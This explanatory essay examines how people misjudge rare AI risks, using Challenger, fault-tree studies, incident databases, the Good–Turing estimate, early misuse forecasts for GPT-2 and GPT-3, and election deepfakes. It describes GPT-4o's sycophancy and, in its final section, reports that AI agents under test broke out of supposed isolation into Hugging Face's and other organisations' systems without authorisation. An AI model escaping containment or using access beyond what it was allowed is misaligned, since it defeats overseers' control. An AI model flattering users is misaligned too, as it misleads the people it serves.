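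The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA reached that position in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers first found O-ring erosion after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They investigated it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that managers had mostly followed procedure and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Warnings that look like a clear pattern in hindsight had seemed weak, mixed or routine at the time.

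On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. They could not show a clear link between cold and O-ring damage, because some warm flights had damaged rings too. But the discussion had left out the flights without damage. When the commission that investigated the accident added them, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The flights without damage were therefore informative, but counting all 24 flights as successes had hidden the link between cold and damage.

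Challenger is a single case, and it became famous because it ended in disaster. Other organisations may accept repeated damage for years without an accident, and few people study them. The case shows how the normalisation of deviance works, but not how often it ends in disaster.

### When rare events get too much attention

People who learn about a risk from a description can make the opposite error. In Hertwig's experiment, those who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were. Prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles, had already described this pattern. A technology that people know mainly from warnings could therefore frighten them more than it should.

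Added detail makes a warning more convincing even though it makes the event described less likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Kahneman and Tversky described a test with 115 people at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations during the following year. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's estimates averaged 0.47% and the first group's averaged 0.14%, although the two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

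Fear can also make people nearly indifferent to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. When the risk was losing $20 in cash, the typical answers were $1 and $18.

Montgomery and Nelson worry that AI scenarios will affect planners in the same way. By one count they cite, 90% of the nuclear war scenarios written at the RAND Corporation in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, even though such an attack was unlikely. Planning for it encouraged the military to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. Similarly, stories about an AI that turns the world into paperclips could draw attention away from more plausible dangers.

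In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophes reduce concern about its other risks. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, reading about existential risk made respondents more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Respondents remained more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophes. This is good evidence that such warnings do not reduce public concern about other risks, at least in the short term. A planning office, however, has limited staff and budget, so time spent on one scenario is unavailable for another.

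### Developers, officials and the public

Developers of generative AI are in some ways like the doctor with the vaccine. Their staff see the systems work every day and rarely see serious harm. That experience is a good guide to common errors but a poor one to rare catastrophes. Developers also learn about risks from warnings, some of which they write themselves. Their position is probably closer to a near miss than to a gamble, and their judgment of the risk depends heavily on whether they see events such as the AI agent incidents of 2026 as successful containment or as luck.

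Officials could overestimate or underestimate rare harms, depending on how vivid the warning is and whether they can imagine the event. They depend more on descriptions, which might lead them to overestimate these harms. But the laboratory descriptions gave exact probabilities, while warnings about AI usually come with no agreed figure. The warnings before 11 September were also descriptions, and the agencies dismissed them.

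The public learns about generative AI both from descriptions, such as headlines and films, and from the experience of using chatbots. Experience can quickly override a description. When people choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they tend to take the certain loss at first, but they come to prefer the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds. Users who have read warnings about a chatbot might lose their caution in the same way after a few harmless conversations, but this is a conjecture.

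Surveys are consistent with the idea that experience makes people less worried, but they don't establish it. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of AI experts. Nearly all the experts had used a chatbot, while about a third of the public had. But experts also know more about the technology, often earn their living from it, and may have entered the field because they were optimistic. The survey question was also about AI in general, and a person can be excited about AI while taking the risk of a rare catastrophe seriously.

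In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) asked 42 experts and 42 laypeople to list the consequences of four AI uses, ranging from existing companion chatbots to a hypothetical end-of-life app, and compared their lists with ones generated by AI agents. The experts named fewer and less far-reaching risks than the agents did, but raters judged the experts' risks more likely. Laypeople raised more emotionally striking concerns. These results are consistent with people listing whatever comes easily to mind, but the study did not vary how participants had learned about AI, so it cannot separate the effects of experience from those of description.

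Applying the gambling experiments to AI policy therefore involves several guesses. The experiments used a few fixed outcomes, small sums of money, and rare events with probabilities between 2.5% and 20%. The gap grew as events became rarer within roughly that range, but nobody knows whether it keeps growing down to one in a million. The gap was also about 20 points when one option was certain, but much smaller when both were risky. A developer deciding whether to release a model may see delay as the safe choice, or as another gamble because a competitor could release first.

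## How lists of possible harms come to resemble past problems

Analysts usually take their lists of possible harms from a standard, a brainstorming session or a record of past failures. These lists mostly contain problems people have already seen, and analysts who work from a list give little weight to anything missing from it.

### Harms left off the list

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) measured how well people allow for what a list leaves out. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, in this case the failure of a car to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

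Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Failures of those kinds now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen sixfold, to 46.8%, but it only doubled. This group put about 85% of failures under the three remaining branches, which should have received 53%.

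In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower estimate of the overall chance that a car would fail to start. This error is more serious for risk analysis because a shorter list of harms can make a technology look safer.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly as the students. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, found that people who knew more about a subject adjusted better for the missing branches, though not fully.

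The students may have had trouble thinking of causes that the diagram did not show. They may also have filed the missing causes under the wrong branch, for example by counting a faulty spark plug as an engine problem. Or they may have trusted whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important, which is often a reasonable assumption. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They concluded that people generally had trouble thinking of unlisted causes, and that unclear branches could add to the problem.

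Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave a more general account. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain support, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support. Naming the parts of a category brings more evidence to mind and so raises its support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI harms on an analyst's list have a support of 8 and "anything else" has a support of 2. The analyst will give "anything else" a probability of 20%. If a colleague names three things it might include and its support rises to 4, the probability becomes 33%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

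In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, people estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause. When people judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, their estimates added up to 73%, closer to the true figure of more than 90%. But judging specific unnatural causes separately raised the total estimate for unnatural causes from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure of less than 10%.

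Adding detail to a list of possible harms does not reliably correct risk estimates, because it raises those that were already too high as well as those that were too low. Slovic and colleagues describe how scientists working on recombinant DNA in the 1970s came to regret mentioning the remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms. The most frightening scenarios received the most publicity, and people in the debate often forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

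The car experiment has a similar limitation because Fischhoff and his co-authors compared groups of people with one another, not with garage records. The 46.8% is only the figure that would have made the groups' answers consistent. The experiment suggests that an analyst will give "everything else" a smaller figure than they would after seeing the missing harms, but it does not show what the correct figure is.

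### Where new scenarios come from

People build new ideas largely out of old ones, which limits how much it helps to think of more scenarios. In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward published studies of this tendency, which he called structured imagination. He asked students to imagine and draw animals from a planet very different from Earth. They were free to invent anything, yet most of their creatures had two matching sides, limbs, and familiar sense organs such as eyes. They also combined features in familiar ways, so students who were told that a creature had feathers, for example, were more likely to give it wings and a beak.

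Structured imagination differs from numerical anchoring, in which people start from a number and adjust it too little. In a 1974 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a rigged wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65 before people guessed what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The typical guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. These people knew what they were estimating and could have corrected their answers by moving further from the anchor. Ward's students had no number to adjust; they started with a known kind of animal and changed some of its features, and any feature they did not think of changing stayed the same. An analyst who has underestimated the number of AI-written phishing emails can raise the estimate, but adjusting estimates will not reveal a harm that the analyst has not thought of.

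Ward studied students' drawings, so his results suggest how risk analysts might go wrong but don't measure how often they do. Starting from familiar cases often works. An analyst who knows about email fraud will correctly expect fraudsters to use language models, and OpenAI's early misuse forecasts included existing abuses such as spam and false news. But an analyst who starts from these cases is much less likely to foresee that some users will become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

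*Profiles of the Future* (1962), by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, describes two ways that forecasts about technology go wrong. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. Clarke's examples include scientists who declared flying machines impossible shortly before the first ones flew. In a failure of imagination, the decisive facts are still unknown and the forecaster does not allow for them. For instance, the philosopher Auguste Comte claimed in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, but within a few decades astronomers were working it out from starlight. Analysts can guard against failures of nerve by taking known trends seriously, but this does not help them anticipate facts that nobody has discovered yet.

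Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford applied Clarke's terms to AI in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020). They thought failures of nerve had become less of a concern, because excitement about AI had led people to expect it to solve almost any problem. They used "failure of imagination" more loosely than Clarke, to mean any picture of the future too simple to capture what a technology will do.

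That year NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to describe the possible harms of their research. Boyarskaya and colleagues read these statements in early drafts of 35 papers. Some authors blamed potential harms entirely on malicious users or careless engineers. Others considered only wars and mass disasters, or suggested that theoretical work was exempt from such questions. One team accepted that its method might fail in extreme circumstances but ruled out any negative consequence for society. In the better statements, authors admitted what they could not foresee or gave specific examples of failure. Boyarskaya and colleagues did not report how common each pattern was, and their sample was small.

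The facts needed to avoid many of these omissions were available, so the omissions were not failures of imagination in Clarke's sense. For example, people had already used sentiment classifiers, which were first built to judge whether a product review is favourable, to predict suicidal intent. An author who called an algorithm neutral could have learned from that example. It is also easy to overlook people who never use a system, such as a professor whom students rate on a website, but authors could have found them by asking who else the system affects.

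A checklist can prompt such questions, but Boyarskaya and colleagues warn that it may also limit the harms people consider. Most checklists are general and do not distinguish well between technologies and the people they affect. Standards can also be out of date. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk were written before general-purpose models appeared, for systems with a narrow range of tasks. An organisation that completes such a checklist may not notice the harms it leaves out, just as the students did not notice what was missing from the shortened fault tree.

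### What users of generative AI notice

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 960 American adults about what could go wrong when people use generative AI. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios, most about a fictional chatbot called Waso. The scenarios illustrated 12 failure modes, recurring ways that an AI system, its developers or its users can fail.

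About half of the participants read only what the user was trying to do, such as finding a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and had to suggest what might go wrong. The others also read about a failure and rated how likely something similar was to happen in real life. In the recipe scenario, Waso suggests a dish containing a cereal with nuts and gives no warning. About 20 people saw each version of each scenario.

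When people had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8% of their answers mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned hallucination, in which a model makes up false information. Users can often notice both in a chatbot's replies. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect and use data, although both are common in published reports of AI incidents. People who did not use generative AI mentioned data collection more often, and Li and colleagues suspect that data collection is one reason some of them avoid the technology.

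The failures that people named most often differed from those they considered most likely. Participants who read about a failure tended to rate it as more likely if it involved how people use AI, such as cheating or not checking its answers. Everyone who read about students using Waso to write their essays rated this as very likely. So people may overlook a problem yet find it obvious once they see it, much as in the fault-tree experiment. But the study's design may explain part of this gap. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, which might have made them less likely to think of users as a source of harm.

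Specific situations also led people to name a wider range of harms. When asked about AI's impact in general, participants mostly named broad problems such as job losses (12.8% of answers), environmental damage (11.6%) and a loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4%). The scenarios led them to also mention physical injury, financial loss and legal trouble. The harms they named depended more on the situation than on the failure mode, and for a given situation they tended to be the same whether or not participants had read about a failure.

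The participants were unusually familiar with the technology, as 93% had used a generative AI tool, so the general public might overlook different things. A more basic limitation is that Li and colleagues took their failure modes from an earlier analysis of publicly reported incidents and based many of the scenarios on individual reports. The survey can therefore show which known failures people miss, but not which future failures they would miss.

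Li and colleagues argue that failure modes are still a good basis for thinking about new situations because new uses of AI keep creating new harms while the underlying ways of failing stay largely the same. This is plausible for hallucination, which can mislead a lawyer as easily as a doctor. It is less clear for "unanticipated use", another of the 12 failure modes. One of the eight experts who checked the scenarios was unsure when a use of a general-purpose chatbot counts as unanticipated. An agent that can send emails and run programs may also fail in ways that have no equivalent in a chatbot.

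### Incident databases as raw material

Several of the scenarios came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, two public collections of real-world events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Both rely heavily on press coverage and on volunteers who submit or edit reports. By one estimate, a single person compiled half of the reports in the AI Incident Database, so that person's interests may have affected which kinds of harm appear in it.

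Press coverage is a poor guide to how common different harms are. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1979 study in which Combs and Slovic examined coverage of deaths in two American newspapers. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the newspapers published more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. They also published about three times as many articles about homicides as about diseases, which killed almost 100 times as many people.

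People's estimates of how often each cause kills correlated with newspaper coverage at about 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. This does not prove that the newspapers caused the mistakes, because editors also respond to what their readers care about. Even so, a database built from news stories will probably contain too many dramatic AI incidents, such as faked videos of celebrities, and too few small, scattered harms, such as slightly worse medical advice for thousands of people.

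These records are still useful to a team designing a product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that matches new AI products with past incidents. A language model, GPT-4o, first labels each product and incident on eight features, including the industry, the intended users and the type of output. A second model scores each incident by how similar its description is to the product's and how many features the two share, with some features weighted more heavily. The tool shows the five highest-scoring incidents, along with AI-written scenarios of how something similar could happen with the new product.

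A language model used as a judge rated the tool's recommendations better than those of a generic alternative in 86.2% of comparisons. Tang and colleagues also watched 21 people use the tool and found that they considered a broader range of risks and justified their judgments more often with evidence from incidents. These users pointed out that the eight features left out considerations such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. Tang and colleagues added 13 features in response, and the tool's recommendations then won 91.4% of comparisons.

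Both percentages measure which recommendations a judge preferred, not whether the products later caused those harms. The tool is also limited to recorded incidents, so a team whose product could cause an unprecedented harm would still receive five past incidents, and the AI-written scenarios would start from those.

Counts of recorded incidents are a poor measure of how fast harm is growing. Tang and colleagues collected 346 incidents for May 2023 to October 2024, about 19 a month, and added 1,688 for November 2024 to June 2026, about 84 a month. Between the same two periods, the number of new AI products they collected fell from 9,688 to 755. Companies are unlikely to have launched over 90% fewer products, so the collection method probably changed. A similar change could explain some of the rise in incidents.

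One model based on the AI Incident Database projects 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030. It assumes the count will keep growing exponentially at the faster pace that began around 2021. When its makers tested the method on 2022 to 2024, it did not always beat a simple average of recent years, but it did much better in 2024, when the count jumped.

The forecast covers recorded incidents, and its makers do not claim that it measures all harm. If the number of harmful events doubled and the share that people recorded tripled, the count would rise sixfold. The model also divides the total among seven known areas of risk, whose shares must add up to 100%, so it cannot predict an incident in an eighth area.

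### Estimating how much is missing

A record of past incidents does contain some information about types of incident that have not occurred yet. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to extract it in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes during the war. According to the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about

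n₁ ÷ N,

where N is the number of incidents so far and n₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once.

Of the N incidents in the record, n₁ are each the only one of their type. These are the incidents whose type would have been new to someone who had seen all the others, and they make up a fraction n₁/N of the record.

The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| Type of incident (invented) | Number of incidents |
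|---|---|
| False information from a chatbot | 90 |
| Fraud using faked voices or images | 60 |
| Leaks of private data | 30 |
| Four other types, two incidents each | 8 |
| Twelve other types, one incident each | 12 |
| Total | 200 |

Twelve types have occurred only once, so the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 12/200, or 6%. The chance of at least one new type among the next ten incidents is roughly 46%. An analyst who looked only at the three common types, which make up 90% of the record, might think the list was nearly complete.

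The estimate depends on how finely an editor sorts the incidents. If the editor merged the 12 rare types into three broader ones with four incidents each, no type would have occurred exactly once and the estimate would fall to zero. If the editor treated every incident as its own type, the estimate would be 100%. The estimate also applies only to the next recorded incident, so it has the same reporting biases as the database. It doesn't measure severity either, so an analyst reassured by a low chance of a new type could still fall for the Lucretius problem if that type is far more harmful than any on record.

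A changing technology undermines the estimate more directly, because the formula assumes that future incidents will come from the same mix as past ones. Suppose that all 200 invented incidents involved chatbots, but that AI agents will cause 30% of next year's incidents, and that half of those will be of new types. The chance that an incident next year is of a new type is then

0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 50% = 19.2%,

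or more than three times the original estimate. Nothing in the chatbot record would have revealed either the 30% or the 50%.

The analyst could apply the formula only to incidents involving agents, but early on there would be very few. If the first five were all of different types, the estimate would be 5/5, a 100% chance that the sixth would also be of a new type. A more useful estimate would require many more incidents, and developers might release a different kind of agent before anyone had collected them.

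## What was feared from generative AI and what came

Companies and researchers have published forecasts of harm from generative AI since at least 2019, so analysts can now compare some of them with what happened. A fair comparison uses documents written before the outcome was known, because people who know an outcome tend to overstate how clearly they foresaw it.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text, and declined to release the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, or produce spam and phishing messages. It added that there might be other misuses it could not yet anticipate. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats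 in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively. Some claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only for publicity.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, from a small version in February to the full one in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, this left time between releases to analyse risks and benefits. In November OpenAI announced that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Misuse was clearly possible, since researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

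The nine quiet months are weak evidence about the full model, because the public did not have it. Readers found text from the second-largest version almost as credible (6.72 out of 10, against 6.91 for the full model), but that version had been available for less than three months. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and it expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more reliable.

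From June 2020, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through its own servers, where it could monitor what customers did much better than with the previous model. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had paid particular attention to influence operations, in which governments or political groups covertly try to sway public opinion, and had designed its rules and detection systems around the risks it anticipated. The hundreds of people and groups it stopped from misusing GPT-3 had a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies, neither of which had featured as prominently in its early assessments.

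OpenAI had included spam on its 2019 list but misjudged how common it would be. The misjudgement affected its safeguards. OpenAI limited the length of the text GPT-3 could produce because past influence operations had used long misleading articles written by people. A later trial showed that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules, and the company came to think that short posts promoting misleading content could be the greater risk.

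OpenAI did not publish counts for each kind of misuse. Its account is good evidence that the mix of misuse differed from the forecast. It is weaker evidence that influence operations were rare, because professional propagandists try harder to avoid detection than people selling pills do.

### Deception in the 2024 elections

Fear of political deception grew after ChatGPT appeared. Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) reported that many experts saw a "near-certain rise in misinformation", and cited estimates that AI might soon produce 99% or more of all information on the internet. In January 2024, when more countries than ever were about to hold national elections, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk.

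Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) disputed these fears in advance. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, they argued that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user saw very few of them, and a small group of strong partisans consumed most of the total. They estimated that generative AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news before people consumed more misinformation than news. They also expected personalised messages to persuade few people, but they based this on the language models of 2023, and it may not hold for later ones.

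After the elections, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in a database compiled by the magazine *WIRED*. Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a cloned one to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. In the United States, the News Literacy Project recorded seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or selectively cut videos, as AI-generated fakes.

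The best-known deepfake of 2024 was a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, its maker told reporters that the audio took him 20 minutes to make and cost $1. Nobody knows whether the call stopped anyone from voting. PolitiFact also quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who said that AI did not drive two of the main false stories in the last weeks of the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

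Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, and they judged intent and cost themselves. They also accept that the database may have many gaps. Their cost argument works best for single fakes, because a propagandist who wanted a thousand would save a lot of money with AI, though he would still need people to see them.

In *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) analysed 215 incidents from the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024. In its announcement of the results, IPIE (2025) reported incidents in 80% of these countries and classed 69% of the incidents as having a harmful role. Kapoor and Narayanan's smaller count looks more reassuring, but it measured something different. They asked whether someone meant to deceive, while the panel recorded how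 reports portrayed an incident's role in the election. An incident can also be harmful without changing a result, and the panel conceded that the effect on any particular election is hard to measure. Both counts are consistent with many campaigns using AI, often badly, and few voters changing their minds because of it.

### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested the same fear at a time when the technology was much better. Experts quoted in Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) worried that deepfakes and misinformation would fill the campaigns. A month before the vote, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) repeated the warning.

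Spending on AI-generated ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million, according to figures from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, cited in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The true increase is uncertain. The project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) describes its count of AI ads as a new line of analysis. The count relies partly on news reports and disclaimers to identify these ads, so it surely misses some.

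Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) correctly predicted a year earlier that one political side would do most of the AI campaigning. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the spending on these ads supported Republican candidates, many of whom lost. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won after one ad showed him defacing a Bible with a crayon.

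The defeats do not show that the ads had no effect. An ad that wins over one voter in a hundred narrows a ten-point defeat to eight points but does not change the winner. The Democrats won by a landslide that many polls had predicted, so small effects would not show in the results. Many of the ads were also too absurd to fool anyone, whereas the earlier warnings had mostly concerned realistic fakes. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a reason that has little to do with the quality of the technology. The political consultants and other creators it studied tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to promote their own side with it, because secret deception carries legal and reputational risks. The consultant behind the fake Biden call, whose audio cost a dollar to make, was fined $6 million.

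Foreign operations that tried covert deception struggled to find an audience. CNA cites a Russian campaign that used more than 150,000 posts on the social network X and over 1,000 automated accounts to reach people in several countries. Three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from within their own circles. Some interference may still come to light, and researchers depend on social media companies for much of the data. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the greater danger is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results don't measure.

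### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A feared harm may fail to appear because people took the warning seriously. The sociologist Robert Merton observed in 1936 that a public prediction becomes part of the situation and can change the outcome. Before the 2024 elections, Aspen Digital spent a year preparing officials, companies and journalists for AI deception, and reported afterwards that the worst cases had not occurred, at least not at scale. Campaigners also feared a public backlash if they used AI, according to The American Prospect (2026). The warnings may have contributed to that fear.

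A quiet election does little to separate a false alarm from a successful defence. Suppose an analyst gives equal probability to two explanations. In one, AI deception would have done little damage anyway. In the other, it would have done serious damage without defences, and the defences had an 80% chance of stopping it. A quiet election is certain under the first explanation and 80% likely under the second, so afterwards the probability of the first is

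0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%.

The analyst's estimate has risen by only six points. A second quiet election with the same defences would raise it to 61%. If the defences had weakened before the second election and had only a 30% chance of success, the estimate would rise to 81% instead. These numbers are invented, but they show why a quiet election is more informative when defences are weaker.

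The 2026 midterms partly fit that description. The US government had cut back its election protection teams in 2025, and *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that federal cooperation with states and companies was weakening. The quiet result counts somewhat against the idea that federal defences had prevented disaster in 2024. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had set up their own election units, about 30 states had laws on deepfakes in campaigns, and voters had had two more years to get used to AI images. IFES's *Brave New Ballot* argues that the limited effects in 2024 are no reason for less vigilance. Removing a defence because nothing happened while it was in place may repeat the mistake of treating near misses as successes.

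### Harms that early assessments gave little room

Other harms became serious although early assessments hardly mentioned them. It is hard to judge now whether these harms were foreseeable, because people tend to rate an outcome as more likely once they know it happened. Baruch Fischhoff, who also led the fault-tree study, showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57%. Other groups read that a different outcome had occurred, and they rated that outcome as more likely too. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and the bias remained.

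People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened. An expert's memory of having expected a harm is therefore poor evidence compared with a dated document.

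Such documents are easy to find for sexualised images of real people. In 2019, the year of GPT-2, the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornography made without consent. Deeptrace was measuring an existing harm, but political deception received more attention. Simon and colleagues complained in 2023 that exaggerated warnings about misinformation could overshadow non-consensual pornography, which disproportionately hurts women.

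The warnings had a slow and partial effect. The United States did not adopt a federal law against publishing such images, the Take It Down Act, until May 2025. In January 2026 regulators in several countries opened investigations after people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

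Written warnings about emotional dependence on chatbots go back even further. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. In a 1976 book he wrote that he was alarmed by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. Yet OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2 listed "more capable dialogue agents" only among the model's useful applications. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind warned that users who saw language models as human might trust and rely on them too much. Simon and colleagues considered chatbots that befriend people in order to feed them misinformation, but set the idea aside in a footnote as entirely speculative. Most of the people who grew attached to a chatbot, however, knew that it was one and had chosen to use it.

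By August 2024, OpenAI had named emotional reliance as a possible risk in its safety report on GPT-4o. It released the model and promised further study. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. The estimate depends on how OpenAI defined those signs, and attachment is not always harmful.

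Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a clear example of a risk that researchers had measured but that did not affect a release decision. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's stated opinions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that some of its testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its pre-release checks had not specifically tested for sycophancy. It had gone ahead because the other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update.

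Someone had described each of these harms years before it became widespread, but the people choosing safeguards had either not planned for them or given them little weight.

### Why some capabilities became harms and others did not

A capability causes harm only if someone wants to use it to do harm, can afford to, can reach the people affected and gets past the defences. Cheaper production therefore makes a large difference only if cost was the main obstacle.

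The main obstacle to political deception was limited attention, as Simon and colleagues argue. In an invented example, 1,000 false posts compete for a million views from people willing to read them, an average of 1,000 views each. If AI multiplies the posts by 100 and the audience stays the same, each post averages 10 views and the total is still a million. The argument would fail if AI enlarged the audience, for example by making false stories persuasive to people who now ignore them.

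A fake sexualised image of a classmate can do damage even if it is sent only to 20 people who know the victim. The main obstacles to making one were skill and time, and generative AI removed both. Fraud is a mixed case. Kapoor and Narayanan left four fake videos of politicians out of their argument about misinformation because the videos were used for financial scams, where a more convincing fake can directly bring in more money.

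People can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot through normal use. Many wanted company or advice and already had the chatbot on their phones, and defences against misuse did not apply to ordinary conversation. OpenAI's early list of harms consisted of things that bad actors might do, so emotional dependence had no obvious place on it.

This account explains the cases after the fact, and an analyst could fit a similar story to almost any outcome. It has some independent support, because Simon and colleagues published the argument about demand a year before the elections it was meant to predict. The same reasoning produced no equally clear forecast for the other harms.

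### AI agents that left their tests

One old fear did come true in a recognisable form. Researchers worried about AI had debated for years whether a sufficiently capable system could escape "boxing", the practice of isolating a dangerous system from the outside world.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations without authorisation during misconfigured tests.

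The incidents match the earlier warnings well but not completely. Early discussions of boxing usually concerned a superhuman system, and the agents of 2026 fell well short of that in many respects. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, whereas many older scenarios involved a bid for power. The incidents confirm that capable agents can cross boundaries their developers thought secure, but not the more extreme forecasts that often accompanied that warning.

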